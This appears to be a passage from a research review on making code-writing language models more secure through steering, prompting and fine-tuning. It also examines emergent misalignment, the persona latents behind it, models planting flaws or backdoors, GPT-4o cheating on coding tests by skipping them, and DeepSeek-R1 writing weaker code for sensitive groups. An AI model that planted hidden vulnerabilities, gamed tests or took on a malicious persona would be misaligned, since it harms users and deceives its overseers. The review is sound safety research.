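For weak random numbers, however, the vectors specific to this flaw made all five models less secure than no steering, while the shared direction made all five more secure, though only by 2 to 5 points. THEA also reduced this flaw least among the three with published figures, so the flaw seems to resist different kinds of steering.

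Across ten misuses, CrypSteer raised the share of secure programs in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and misuse. The share rose from 67 to 94% for weak message authentication in Llama but fell from 69 to 63% for predictable salts in DeepSeek. The joint result fell in 8 combinations, half of them on Qwen2.5-Coder. An average gain for a shared vector can therefore hide both large improvements and some harm.

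### CrypSteer against two other directions

Lu and colleagues also compared CrypSteer with directions they built following the methods of SCS-Code and of Sandoval and colleagues. For the SCS-Code method, they turned all 48,000 pairs into two-choice questions and read the activations at the answer. For the Sandoval method, they wrote 144 pairs of instructions, each asking for the same function once with a secure choice and once with an insecure one, and read the activations at the last token. Each cell again gives the percentage of programs that were secure, then the percentage that were both secure and valid.

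| Model | SCS-Code version | Sandoval version | CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75.5 / 58.5 | 66.6 / 50.6 | 77.1 / 57.2 |
| CodeGemma | 51.5 / 25.0 | 51.2 / 23.8 | 56.7 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.2 / 50.1 | 60.3 / 45.1 | 67.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.4 / 51.4 | 64.4 / 51.0 | 69.5 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 55.0 | 63.4 / 56.6 | 68.7 / 60.9 |

CrypSteer produced the most secure programs on every model. On the joint measure, it clearly beat the SCS-Code version only on DeepSeek, and the SCS-Code version was slightly ahead on Llama.

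The team caution that they didn't tune the layer or the strength for the other two methods. They also didn't test Sandoval's method as designed, because they averaged its contrasts into a single vector instead of using a separate one for each flaw. Neither method had the benefit of equal lengths. The fairest comparison for the SCS-Code version is with the plain average of repair vectors. The SCS-Code version had the better joint result on four of the five models, though the difference was tiny on one of them. So reading activations from whole programs isn't clearly better than reading them from answers to questions.

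DeepSeek's results are a reason not to generalise from this table. It gained more from SCS-Code than any other model in the tests by Wendlinger and colleagues, but here it did slightly worse with the SCS-Code version than with no steering.

### Does this extend beyond cryptography?

Security flaws probably have partly shared and partly separate directions. Wendlinger and colleagues found the same combination in more varied code. Their security vectors from Python, C++ and Java pairs had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with one another. A simple classifier using Llama 3.1's activations could also partly distinguish four groups of flaws, such as memory errors and unsafe deserialization, with an F1 score of up to 0.72. Like the classifiers of Melo and colleagues, though, it may have picked up what the programs do rather than the flaws themselves.

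Their single vector raised the average secure-pass rate on a benchmark with 34 CWEs, but the scores for individual flaws were very uneven. With steering, all the distinct programs that Llama 3.1 wrote for the SQL injection tasks passed the static analysers. None passed for code injection or for log injection, where an attacker plants false entries in a program's log. There are no unsteered scores for these flaws, so the SQL injection programs might have passed without steering. Yan and Yao's separate vectors for code injection did lower its vulnerability rate in the same model, though on a different benchmark.

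Yu and colleagues' results are also some evidence against a shared vector. When they applied all nine corrections at every token, they were in effect steering with a single vector, the sum of the nine. If the nine flaws had a strong shared direction, the sum should have preserved it, and subtracting the sum should have done harm, but on the 7B model it did not.

A shared vector could also be combined with separate ones for the flaws it misses. Sandoval leaves open whether separate vectors interfere with each other when a program has several risks at once. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* proposes a similar combination of edits to a model's weights, with separate edits for input validation, resource management and safe API selection.

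Lu and colleagues wrote a program in each language with ten cryptographic operations, each of which could be secure or insecure, and measured all 1,024 combinations along the shared direction. From the fully insecure program and the ten programs with a single repair, they predicted the other 1,013 by adding the effects of the individual repairs. The predictions explained a median of 97% of the variation, though only 62% in the worst case, CodeGemma on TypeScript. This is encouraging, but the models were reading finished programs, so it doesn't show that several vectors would work together while a model writes.

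Cryptography is also a favourable case for a single direction because most of the ten repairs only replace a value, setting or call with a safer one. Unsafe deserialization and SQL injection can often be fixed the same way, so they are reasonable candidates for sharing a direction with the cryptographic repairs. Path traversal and buffer overflows often need a new check, whose form depends on the program. Nobody seems to have tested a direction built from cryptographic repairs on any of these four flaws.

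## Is malicious code represented differently from careless code?

Models probably represent malicious code differently from careless code, in the sense that they represent malicious intent and that training on insecure code can strengthen this representation. But the latents that researchers have linked to it concern villains and sarcasm, not code. Nobody seems to have found a latent that is active on a deliberately planted flaw but not on the same flaw written by mistake.

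An SQL query built by joining strings is open to injection whether its author was in a hurry or wanted to steal the table, so any representation of sabotage has to come from the context around the flawed line. A model's activations on that line depend on everything before it, so they can vary with the request, the comments, the variable names or a long run of similar flaws.

### Insecure code that spoils other answers

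Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant replies with vulnerable code and never mentions the flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the rate of malicious answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

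Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user requests for an educational purpose. Neither made the model misbehave elsewhere, so flawed code alone can't be the cause. The request changes what the code implies about its author, because adding a flaw is dishonest only when the user hasn't asked for it and isn't told. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the largest increase was in deception, at 23 percentage points, compared with 13 on their general test of misalignment. They take this as a hint that the model treats undisclosed insecure code as similar to deception.

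Neither control contains honest mistakes, though, so the experiment distinguishes hidden flaws from requested ones but doesn't directly test whether sabotage is represented differently from carelessness.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the effect with personas, the kinds of character a model can write as:

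```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas p of
                     P(answer | prompt, p) × P(p | prompt)
```

Fine-tuning on code with undisclosed flaws raises the probability of a malicious persona on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. When the flawed code is presented as educational, fine-tuning raises the probability of a teacher persona instead.

The same idea may explain why a model might infer malice rather than carelessness. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a flaw in 30% of programs and a saboteur in 90%. The table shows how probable a particular sequence of ten programs is for each.

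| Ten programs | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| All ten flawed | 0.000006 | 0.35 |
| Three flawed | 0.002 | 0.00000007 |

If a saboteur puts flaws in 90% of programs and a careless programmer in 30%, the saboteur is about 59,000 times as likely to produce ten flawed programs out of ten, and the careless programmer is about 30,000 times as likely to produce three out of ten. These rates are invented, and fine-tuning isn't literally this calculation. But every program in the original data had a flaw, which is much better evidence of intent than any one of the programs.

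### The latents behind it in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on bad advice in eight fields such as health and law. Using 44 questions that might provoke a malicious answer, they then compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning.

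They kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most, averaged over the models trained on insecure code or obviously bad advice, and steered the original GPT-4o by adding each one's direction at every token. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they raised the strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Ten latents remained that produced clear misbehaviour. The four strongest were these:

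| Latent | Rank by increase | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | Long passages of deliberately bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | Sarcastic reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |

The other six concern fiction, understatement, harsh reviews, first-person stories and descriptions of what not to do. None is about code or security. The selection method made this result more likely, because the questions weren't about code and the team chose latents by their effect on general misbehaviour. A latent for planted vulnerabilities could also have risen but been excluded.

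Amplifying the toxic-persona latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misbehaviour. The latent also distinguishes ordinary prompts from jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character (AUROC 0.96), which supports calling it a persona.

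This latent increased in all of the misaligned models, including the one trained on insecure code. But that model misbehaved less than those trained on bad advice, its mix of active latents was the most unusual, and its bad answers more often involved control or violations of privacy.

Wang and colleagues also mixed secure and insecure code in different proportions. Even mild misbehaviour required about 75% insecure code, which fits the example of the careless programmer. The toxic-persona latent's activation rose clearly with only 5% insecure code, which fits that example less well. A model wrote the insecure programs to be insecure on purpose, so perhaps each one carries some sign of intent.

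More direct evidence came from a reasoning model, a version of o3-mini without safety training that the team rewarded for writing insecure code. In its written reasoning on an unrelated question, the model planned to answer in character as a "bad boy persona". Training GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, for example by skipping them, didn't make it generally malicious, but it became more deceptive and its toxic-persona latent became somewhat more active. Amplifying a separate latent for lying and deceit increased false answers about tools, which may be closer to what a saboteur needs than villainous speech.

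### Did anyone measure the code?

Wang and colleagues measured the security of generated code when they changed the training data. They discuss steering only for other behaviour, such as illegal recommendations and wrong answers, so they don't show that amplifying the toxic persona makes GPT-4o write vulnerable code.

The training results suggest that insecure code and general malice can occur separately. As the share of insecure code in the training data grew, the model started writing vulnerable code slightly before it misbehaved elsewhere. The team also retrained the misaligned model on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5% of its answers to the general questions were still malicious. But at the end of the retraining, it was more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code was.

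A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. The team fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, measured how this changed the activations just before the answer began, and examined the 200 latents whose directions best matched the change. In layer 11 of Llama, one latent is most active on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil character. When the team amplified it, the model produced text wishing for an attack on a nuclear power plant. Another Llama latent concerns psychological manipulation. In layer 15 of Qwen, the team found latents for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm.

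Ablating ten such latents in one layer considerably reduced but did not eliminate each fine-tuned model's misbehaviour. Many of the latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less strongly, so an increase alone isn't proof of malice. These results support the existence of persona latents outside GPT-4o, but they provide little evidence about code, because the models in this experiment were not trained on insecure programs and were tested only on general questions.

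### Training on real mistakes

An appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues comes closest to comparing malicious code with careless code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable human-written functions from public software projects, taken from the PrimeVul dataset. Presumably almost all of these flaws were accidental. As long as the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were malicious. The toxic-persona latent was barely active, whereas it responded strongly to the synthetic insecure code.

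One would expect this if the model distinguishes careless code from malicious code, but there are other explanations. GPT-4o quickly became incoherent when trained on human-written text, so the team had to use early checkpoints. The functions also came without the surrounding code, and GPT-4o made up the requests afterwards. Most importantly, the model may not have detected many of the flaws, which would leave it no basis for inferring anything about whoever wrote them. Melo and colleagues found that linear classifiers could barely tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones in real C code, whereas a program that a model writes to be insecure is likely to contain a textbook flaw.

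A fairer test would use the same programs twice, once with signs that the flaw was an oversight and once with signs that it was deliberate.

### Learning the flaws without the malice

If insecure code and malice have separate representations, it should be possible to teach a model one without the other. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues did this in 2025 with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT). They looked for directions that correspond to the unwanted concept, using either PCA or an SAE, and removed them from the activations during fine-tuning. For a direction d of length 1, the removal is

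```
x' = x − (x · d) d
```

In the toy model from the first section, x = (1, 2, 1) and latent 3 has the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Here x · d is 1.4, and x' is (0.16, 2, −0.12), which has no component along d. Ablating the latent gave (0.1, 2, −0.2), which still has a small component along d because clamping removes only what the SAE attributes to that latent.

While direction d is removed, training can't reduce the error by making the model more malicious along d, so the model has to learn insecure coding in some other way. After training, the team stopped removing d and tested the model.

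Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32B coding model. GRASP fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant direction in the change to each block of weights. It then restarts the fine-tuning and blocks changes in those directions. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were malicious, and the percentage of programs written for 1,000 new coding prompts that were vulnerable.

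| Training on insecure code | Malicious answers | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code on 39.9% of the prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that by 54 percentage points. CAFT with PCA directions kept 83% of the increase while removing seven-eighths of the malicious answers. CAFT with SAE latents removed only two-fifths of them, so the latents people selected seem to have covered the concept less completely. GRASP kept 97% of the increase and removed every malicious answer.

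A model can therefore write insecure code without moving towards general malice. It may not represent the remaining flaws as mistakes either, because it may have learned only a rule for producing vulnerable code, without representing an author. Malice also seems to occupy more than one direction. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction they had built from labelled malicious and harmless answers, 0.6% of answers were malicious after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had come to use other directions.

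Later studies separate the two in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. Only 2 of their 12 open models developed the misbehaviour consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. When they used LoRA, 3.4% of answers were malicious and the activations moved towards the persona direction. When they updated all the weights, 0.3% of answers were malicious and the activations moved slightly away from that direction.

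*BLOCK-EM* (2026) finds SAE latents that contribute to the misbehaviour and penalises the model during training only when it amplifies them in the harmful direction. Such methods need care because removing a persona can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona during full training on bad medical advice, malicious answers rose from about 24% to 50%.

The link between insecure code and malice can also survive later training. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that the suppression depends on the prompt. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. It gave almost no malicious answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding, it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. An evaluator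 who tests such a model only on ordinary conversation could miss the persona that appears in coding contexts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides a possible case in a released model. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Taiwan", and ran each combination five times. Another language model scored the security of the code. It agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 samples.

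Without these additions, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported earlier CrowdStrike figures that showed a larger effect, with flaws in about 23% of ordinary responses and more than 42% of responses to some sensitive requests.

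The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each variation produced 250 programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, a gap of 8 points would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or in three or four of 120 comparisons. The pattern across several related groups is harder to explain by chance.

In *gersonkroiz's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gersonkroiz reports trying to reproduce the effect and finding no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz ran two of the triggers and a control on 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, using static analysis instead of a language-model judge. But with 282 programs per condition, a test would miss a real gap of 8 points about a third of the time. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its setup.

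CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment in reverse. Political training may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that make the model behave badly in general, including when it codes. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists two other explanations, deliberate sabotage and weaker training code from some regions.

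CrowdStrike's examples don't look much like sabotage. One program for a Tibetan bank had a hard-coded secret, but it also wasn't valid PHP, and a saboteur would want the program to run. An app for a Uyghur community did run, but it left its administration page open to everyone. The reasoning CrowdStrike quotes is about whether to help Falun Gong and includes no plan to add a flaw. General reluctance or confusion could produce all of this. Nobody seems to have checked whether the trigger words activate a persona direction inside DeepSeek-R1, and that test would be more informative than the code alone.

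### A latent for backdoors and a latent for flaws

Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for unsafe code and backdoors can't be treated as separate latents for careless and malicious code. Templeton and colleagues don't report testing both on the same programs. They also found the unsafe-code latent, the more general of the two, using programs with deliberate flaws. These were adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, which is also the source of Betley and colleagues' insecure code.

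The direction for malice seems too broad to detect backdoors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models trained on different kinds of harmful data converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. Bad medical advice and insecure code both strengthen this direction, so it can't by itself identify a backdoor such as a planted password check.

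Suppressing that direction is also unlikely to make everyday code much safer. The models trained with CAFT and GRASP showed little or no general malice but still wrote vulnerable programs on 85 to 92% of prompts, and the original model did so on 40% without any such training. Suppression might help against a model that plants backdoors because it has taken on a malicious persona, but it would help less when a model writes a backdoor because a user asked for it.

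## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

On small open models, steering has beaten simple prompts and a basic form of fine-tuning, mainly because it breaks less code. It is less clear whether steering beats the best training methods, because their reported gains are larger than those of most steering methods but come from different tests. Prompting also seems to work better on stronger models than on the small ones used in steering research. Asking GPT-4 to criticise and rewrite its own code removed about two-thirds of the flaws that an analyser found.

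### DuoSteer against hints and fine-tuning

The most direct comparison is in Yan and Yao's *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared DuoSteer, which steers separately towards security and correctness, with hint prompting and fine-tuning. For hint prompting, a method from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, which they had both worked on, the prompt listed mistakes to avoid for the flaw under test. For fine-tuning, they retrained all the model's weights on 5,000 programs that were both safe and correct, 1,000 for each flaw.

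Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs followed by the percentage of correct ones.

| Flaw | Unchanged model | Hints | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
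| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 | 16.8 / 40.1 | 37.3 / 44.7 | 15.8 / 65.2 |

Hints reduced the vulnerability rate by 25 points on average, nearly as much as DuoSteer's 26. But correctness fell by 18 points with hints, while it rose by 7.5 with DuoSteer. In the extreme case, unsafe deserialization, hints cut the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 11.8%, but only 8 of the 51 programs were correct, down from 30. With DuoSteer, 48 were correct and CodeQL flagged none, which shows that the tasks have safe solutions.

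Fine-tuning raised the vulnerability rate for two of the five flaws, cross-site scripting and certificate validation. For code injection, only one of 51 programs was correct after fine-tuning.

DuoSteer had a higher joint score (the share of programs that were correct times the share that CodeQL didn't flag) than hints or fine-tuning on every flaw. Hints lowered the joint score on four flaws and raised it only for cross-site scripting, from 40.7 to 72.8, where DuoSteer reached 79.1. On path traversal, all three methods lowered the score, from 48.9 for the unchanged model to 43.0 with DuoSteer, 40.4 with hints and 39.3 with fine-tuning.

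The joint score assumes that correctness and security are unrelated, so it doesn't measure the secure-pass rate, the share of programs that are both correct and secure. With hints on cross-site scripting, 86.3% of programs are correct and 15.7% are vulnerable, so the secure-pass rate could be anywhere from 70.6% to 84.3%. For DuoSteer, the range is 78.4% to 82.3%, so hints might have done better on this flaw. DuoSteer's lead over hints is certain only for certificate validation and unsafe deserialization, where the ranges don't overlap.

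### How strong were the two alternatives?

Yan and Yao gave DuoSteer more chances to do well than the alternatives. For each flaw, they reported DuoSteer's results with the number of heads and the two steering strengths that worked best on the test tasks, while each alternative had only one setting. When they chose DuoSteer's settings on separate data, its joint score was still ahead on all five flaws. But its lead over hints shrank to 1.6 points on path traversal and about 3 on cross-site scripting and code injection, where one task is worth 1 to 2 points. They tested statistical significance only against the unchanged model.

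The hints used in the comparison with DuoSteer may not have been the best available. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* found that good hints, which explained how the named flaw could arise in the particular task, improved security by 9.6% more on average than poor ones. The hints in the DuoSteer comparison seem to have come from a ready-made list for each flaw. The prompt also asked for only code, so the model could not reason through the hints before it started writing.

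The fine-tuning run was short, with about 150 updates in 18 minutes on four GPUs. It produced one model for all five flaws, whereas DuoSteer used different vectors and strengths for each. The training data contained only safe programs, with no examples of the mistakes the model was supposed to avoid. The source of the data is also unclear. Yan and Yao had too few programs that were both safe and correct to build a correctness vector without generating more, yet they found 1,000 per flaw for fine-tuning.

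The fine-tuned model got only one of 51 code injection tasks right, so it is a weak baseline. The comparison is good evidence that DuoSteer beats these versions of prompting and fine-tuning, but other versions have done much better.

### Hints and steering together

Yan and Yao also combined DuoSteer with hints to the model, without adjusting DuoSteer's settings. The combination scored higher than hints alone on three flaws, but higher than DuoSteer alone on only two: path traversal (47.4 versus 43.0) and code injection (18.9 versus 17.2). Even the combined score on path traversal was slightly below the unchanged model's.

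For unsafe deserialization, combining steering with hints gave a joint score of 52.6, compared with 94.1 for steering alone and 13.8 for hints alone. The hints still made the model write incorrect programs, and steering only partly offset this effect.

Yan and Yao compared how hints and steering act inside the model by looking at the attention head that mattered most for each flaw. They measured how much hints changed the head's average output, using only tasks where the hints had turned a vulnerable program into a safe one. The change was about six times as large as the ordinary variation between prompts but almost perpendicular to the security vector, with an absolute cosine below 0.02 for every flaw.

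Yan and Yao take this as a sign that hints and steering complement each other. If steering moves the activations by (1, 0) and hints move them by (0, 1), the two together give (1, 1) and neither undoes the other. However, unrelated directions in a head's 128 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.09. The measurement shows only that hints don't push along the security vector at that head. On three of the five flaws, the benefits of hints and steering didn't add together.

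### How much can a better prompt do?

A general instruction to write secure code does little for many models. Blain and Noiseux gave five models the same 50 prompts with and without a system prompt asking for security best practices and guards against integer overflow. The system prompt lowered the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250. The rate fell by 12 points for Mistral Large and 8 for GPT-4o, stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose by 2 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

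Memory allocation hardly improved, even though the instruction mentioned the problem. A typical line looked like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, the multiplication wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If n is 1,073,741,825 and an integer takes 4 bytes, the product is 4, so the program reserves space for only one integer. Safe code checks n first. Blain and Noiseux think models learned to omit this check because most C code on the internet lacks it. Their result may apply less to flaws with a well-known safe version, and they did see modest gains on authentication and cryptography. They also founded the company that makes the tool they used to detect the flaws.

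The wording of the prompt matters more than this suggests. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested seven prompts on 150 Python tasks. The table gives the average number of weaknesses the analyser Bandit found per program.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for code | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.756 |
| The word "secure" added | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
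| Countermeasures for the likely flaw listed | 0.379 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
| Request to prevent the top CWE weaknesses | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.452 | 0.464 | 0.547 |
| Role of a security expert | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.666 |
| Self-critique | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.265 |

In the self-critique prompt, the model writes the program, looks for security problems in it, and then rewrites it based on its critique. This lowered GPT-4's count by 65%, compared with 12% for adding the word "secure". The older models improved less, by 25% for GPT-3 and 28% for GPT-3.5, perhaps because a critique helps only if the model can find the flaw and fix it. Telling the model to act as a security expert was among the least useful prompts for all three models.

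Self-critique also raised the average length of GPT-4's programs from 17 lines to 40. Tony and colleagues read each program to check that it was complete and attempted the task, and 143 of the 150 passed. But they didn't run any tests, so they could have missed the kind of damage that hints did to Llama's code.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts in *BaxBench*, a benchmark of 392 tasks. Each task is to write the complete server side of a small web application. One prompt didn't mention security, one included a general reminder to follow best practices, and one listed every vulnerability the application might have and how to avoid it. They checked every program with functional tests and then attacked it with exploits written by security experts.

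The general reminder considerably raised the secure-pass rate of the three reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other models didn't improve significantly. The detailed list gave every model its highest secure-pass rate, but generally reduced the number of working programs. The list is also unrealistic, since a developer who could write it would already have done much of the security work.

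Making code secure can make it less likely to be correct, because secure programs are longer on average and more code leaves more room for error. One task, for example, is to write a calculator that receives a formula as text. In most languages, the easy solution is to run the formula as code, but this also runs anything else a user sends. A safe program has to check the input first. The safe programs for this task were 15% longer on average, compared with about 6% across all tasks.

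These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. If the pattern still holds, prompting should be more useful on today's models than it was on Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The weak results for hints and for the security comment that Wendlinger and colleagues compared with SCS-Code all come from models with 16 billion parameters or fewer.

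### From SVEN to SafeCoder

The first methods for training models to write safer code relied on small sets of real vulnerabilities. SVEN, from 2023, falls between training and steering because it trains only vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses 803 pairs of programs to learn one sequence of vectors for secure code and another for insecure code.

SafeCoder followed in 2024 and trains the model itself. It mixes security examples with ordinary programming tasks, so that the model learns to follow instructions and avoid flaws at the same time. In simplified form, the training minimises

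```
loss = − log P(answers to ordinary tasks)
       − log P(secure code)
       − log (1 − P(insecure code))
```

The last term penalises the model for assigning high probability to insecure code. The penalty is 2.3 for an insecure token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1.

Good training examples are hard to find. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of 145 million GitHub code changes for SafeCoder yielded 465 usable entries. One reason is that programmers fix most of their insecure code before they publish it, so those mistakes never appear in public data.

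### Generating the training data

ProSec avoids the shortage by getting the model to make mistakes. Xu and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewrite ordinary programming tasks to make a particular flaw more likely. A task about formatting text might become one about showing a user's comment on a web page, which makes cross-site scripting more likely. Writing the tasks cost about $5 per flaw.

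The model being trained then attempted these tasks, and a static analyser picked out the vulnerable answers. Xu and colleagues told the model what was wrong, asked it to fix the code, and kept the fixes that passed the analyser. Training on these pairs of vulnerable and fixed code raises the probability of the fixed version relative to the vulnerable one.

Training only on these pairs would teach the model to add security code everywhere. It might clean text for a web page even when the program only prints to a terminal. The training data therefore also includes ordinary tasks, in which normal code is preferred to the security-heavy fix. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of these ordinary pairs, the vulnerability rate fell to about 6%, but the model solved only 12 to 15% of the functional tests. With 70% of the pairs, chosen by their selection method, the vulnerability rate was 26%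 and the model solved 45% of the tests.

On CyberSecEval, ProSec lowered the vulnerability rate of Phi-3 Mini from 50.6% to 33.5% and that of Code Llama 7B from 52.0% to 26.0%. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data lowered it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. Scores on ordinary programming tests rose slightly with ProSec. However, the same analyser seems to have filtered the training data and scored the CyberSecEval results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what it detects.

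### Training on the tokens that matter

A secure program and its insecure twin often differ in only a few tokens. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, designed localized preference optimization (LPO) to concentrate on these. In the SQL example, it compares the placeholder with the string-joining and leaves the rest of the query out of the comparison:

```
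Δ = β × [ sum of log P over differing secure tokens / secure length
        − sum of log P over differing insecure tokens / insecure length ]

loss = − log σ(Δ − γ)
       − ε × (sum of log P over the other secure tokens / secure length)
```

Here Δ measures how strongly the model prefers the secure tokens, γ is the target margin, and β and ε are fixed weights. The last term keeps the model good at writing the rest of the program.

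Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o write nearly 10,000 pairs of Python programs covering 431 CWE categories. Analysers flagged 37.4% of the supposedly secure versions, so GPT-4o revised them once using the analysers' feedback, which reduced the flagged share to 12.7%. More rounds of revision produced overcomplicated code and a worse model.

The model first learns, through ordinary fine-tuning, to write a short explanation of the possible flaw before the secure program. It is then trained with LPO. The table gives the percentage of programs with at least one flaw of any kind on the SecurityEval benchmark, then the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

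| Model | Unchanged | SafeCoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | With LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56.0 / 47.0 | 50.9 / 51.7 | 29.3 / 50.5 | 20.9 / 51.3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 55.6 / 30.4 | 51.7 / 36.5 | 31.1 / 36.5 | 15.6 / 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6 / 27.4 | 50.3 / 32.8 | 27.4 / 37.1 | 14.7 / 28.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3 / 33.2 | 49.8 / 42.1 | 31.6 / 38.2 | 11.4 / 38.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples from GPT-4o made all four models safer on all four security benchmarks and better at HumanEval, as its column shows. Yan and Yao called fine-tuning brittle because, in their comparison, it made some flaws more common and broke a lot of code. Fine-tuning doesn't have to be brittle, so their data or short training run may explain much of the problem.

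Removing parts of LPO from StarCoder2's training shows what each contributes. When the loss covered all tokens, 32.0% of programs were flawed, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Without the term for the other secure tokens, only 8.0% were flawed, but the HumanEval score fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. The model had started writing incoherent code in which analysers find no flaws. Without the written explanation, security got slightly worse and the HumanEval score fell to 18.8%.

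LPO also helped with flaws outside the training data. When Hasan and colleagues removed from that data all the CWEs that appear in two of the benchmarks, StarCoder2's rate of insecure code on SecurityEval was 16.6%, compared with 11.4% with the full data and 56.3% for the unchanged model. A steering vector made for one flaw can't be expected to help with other flaws, although CrypSteer's shared vector did something similar within cryptography.

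As with ProSec, the analysers that helped create the training data also scored the results. There is also no secure-pass rate, just as there is none for Mixture of Corrections.

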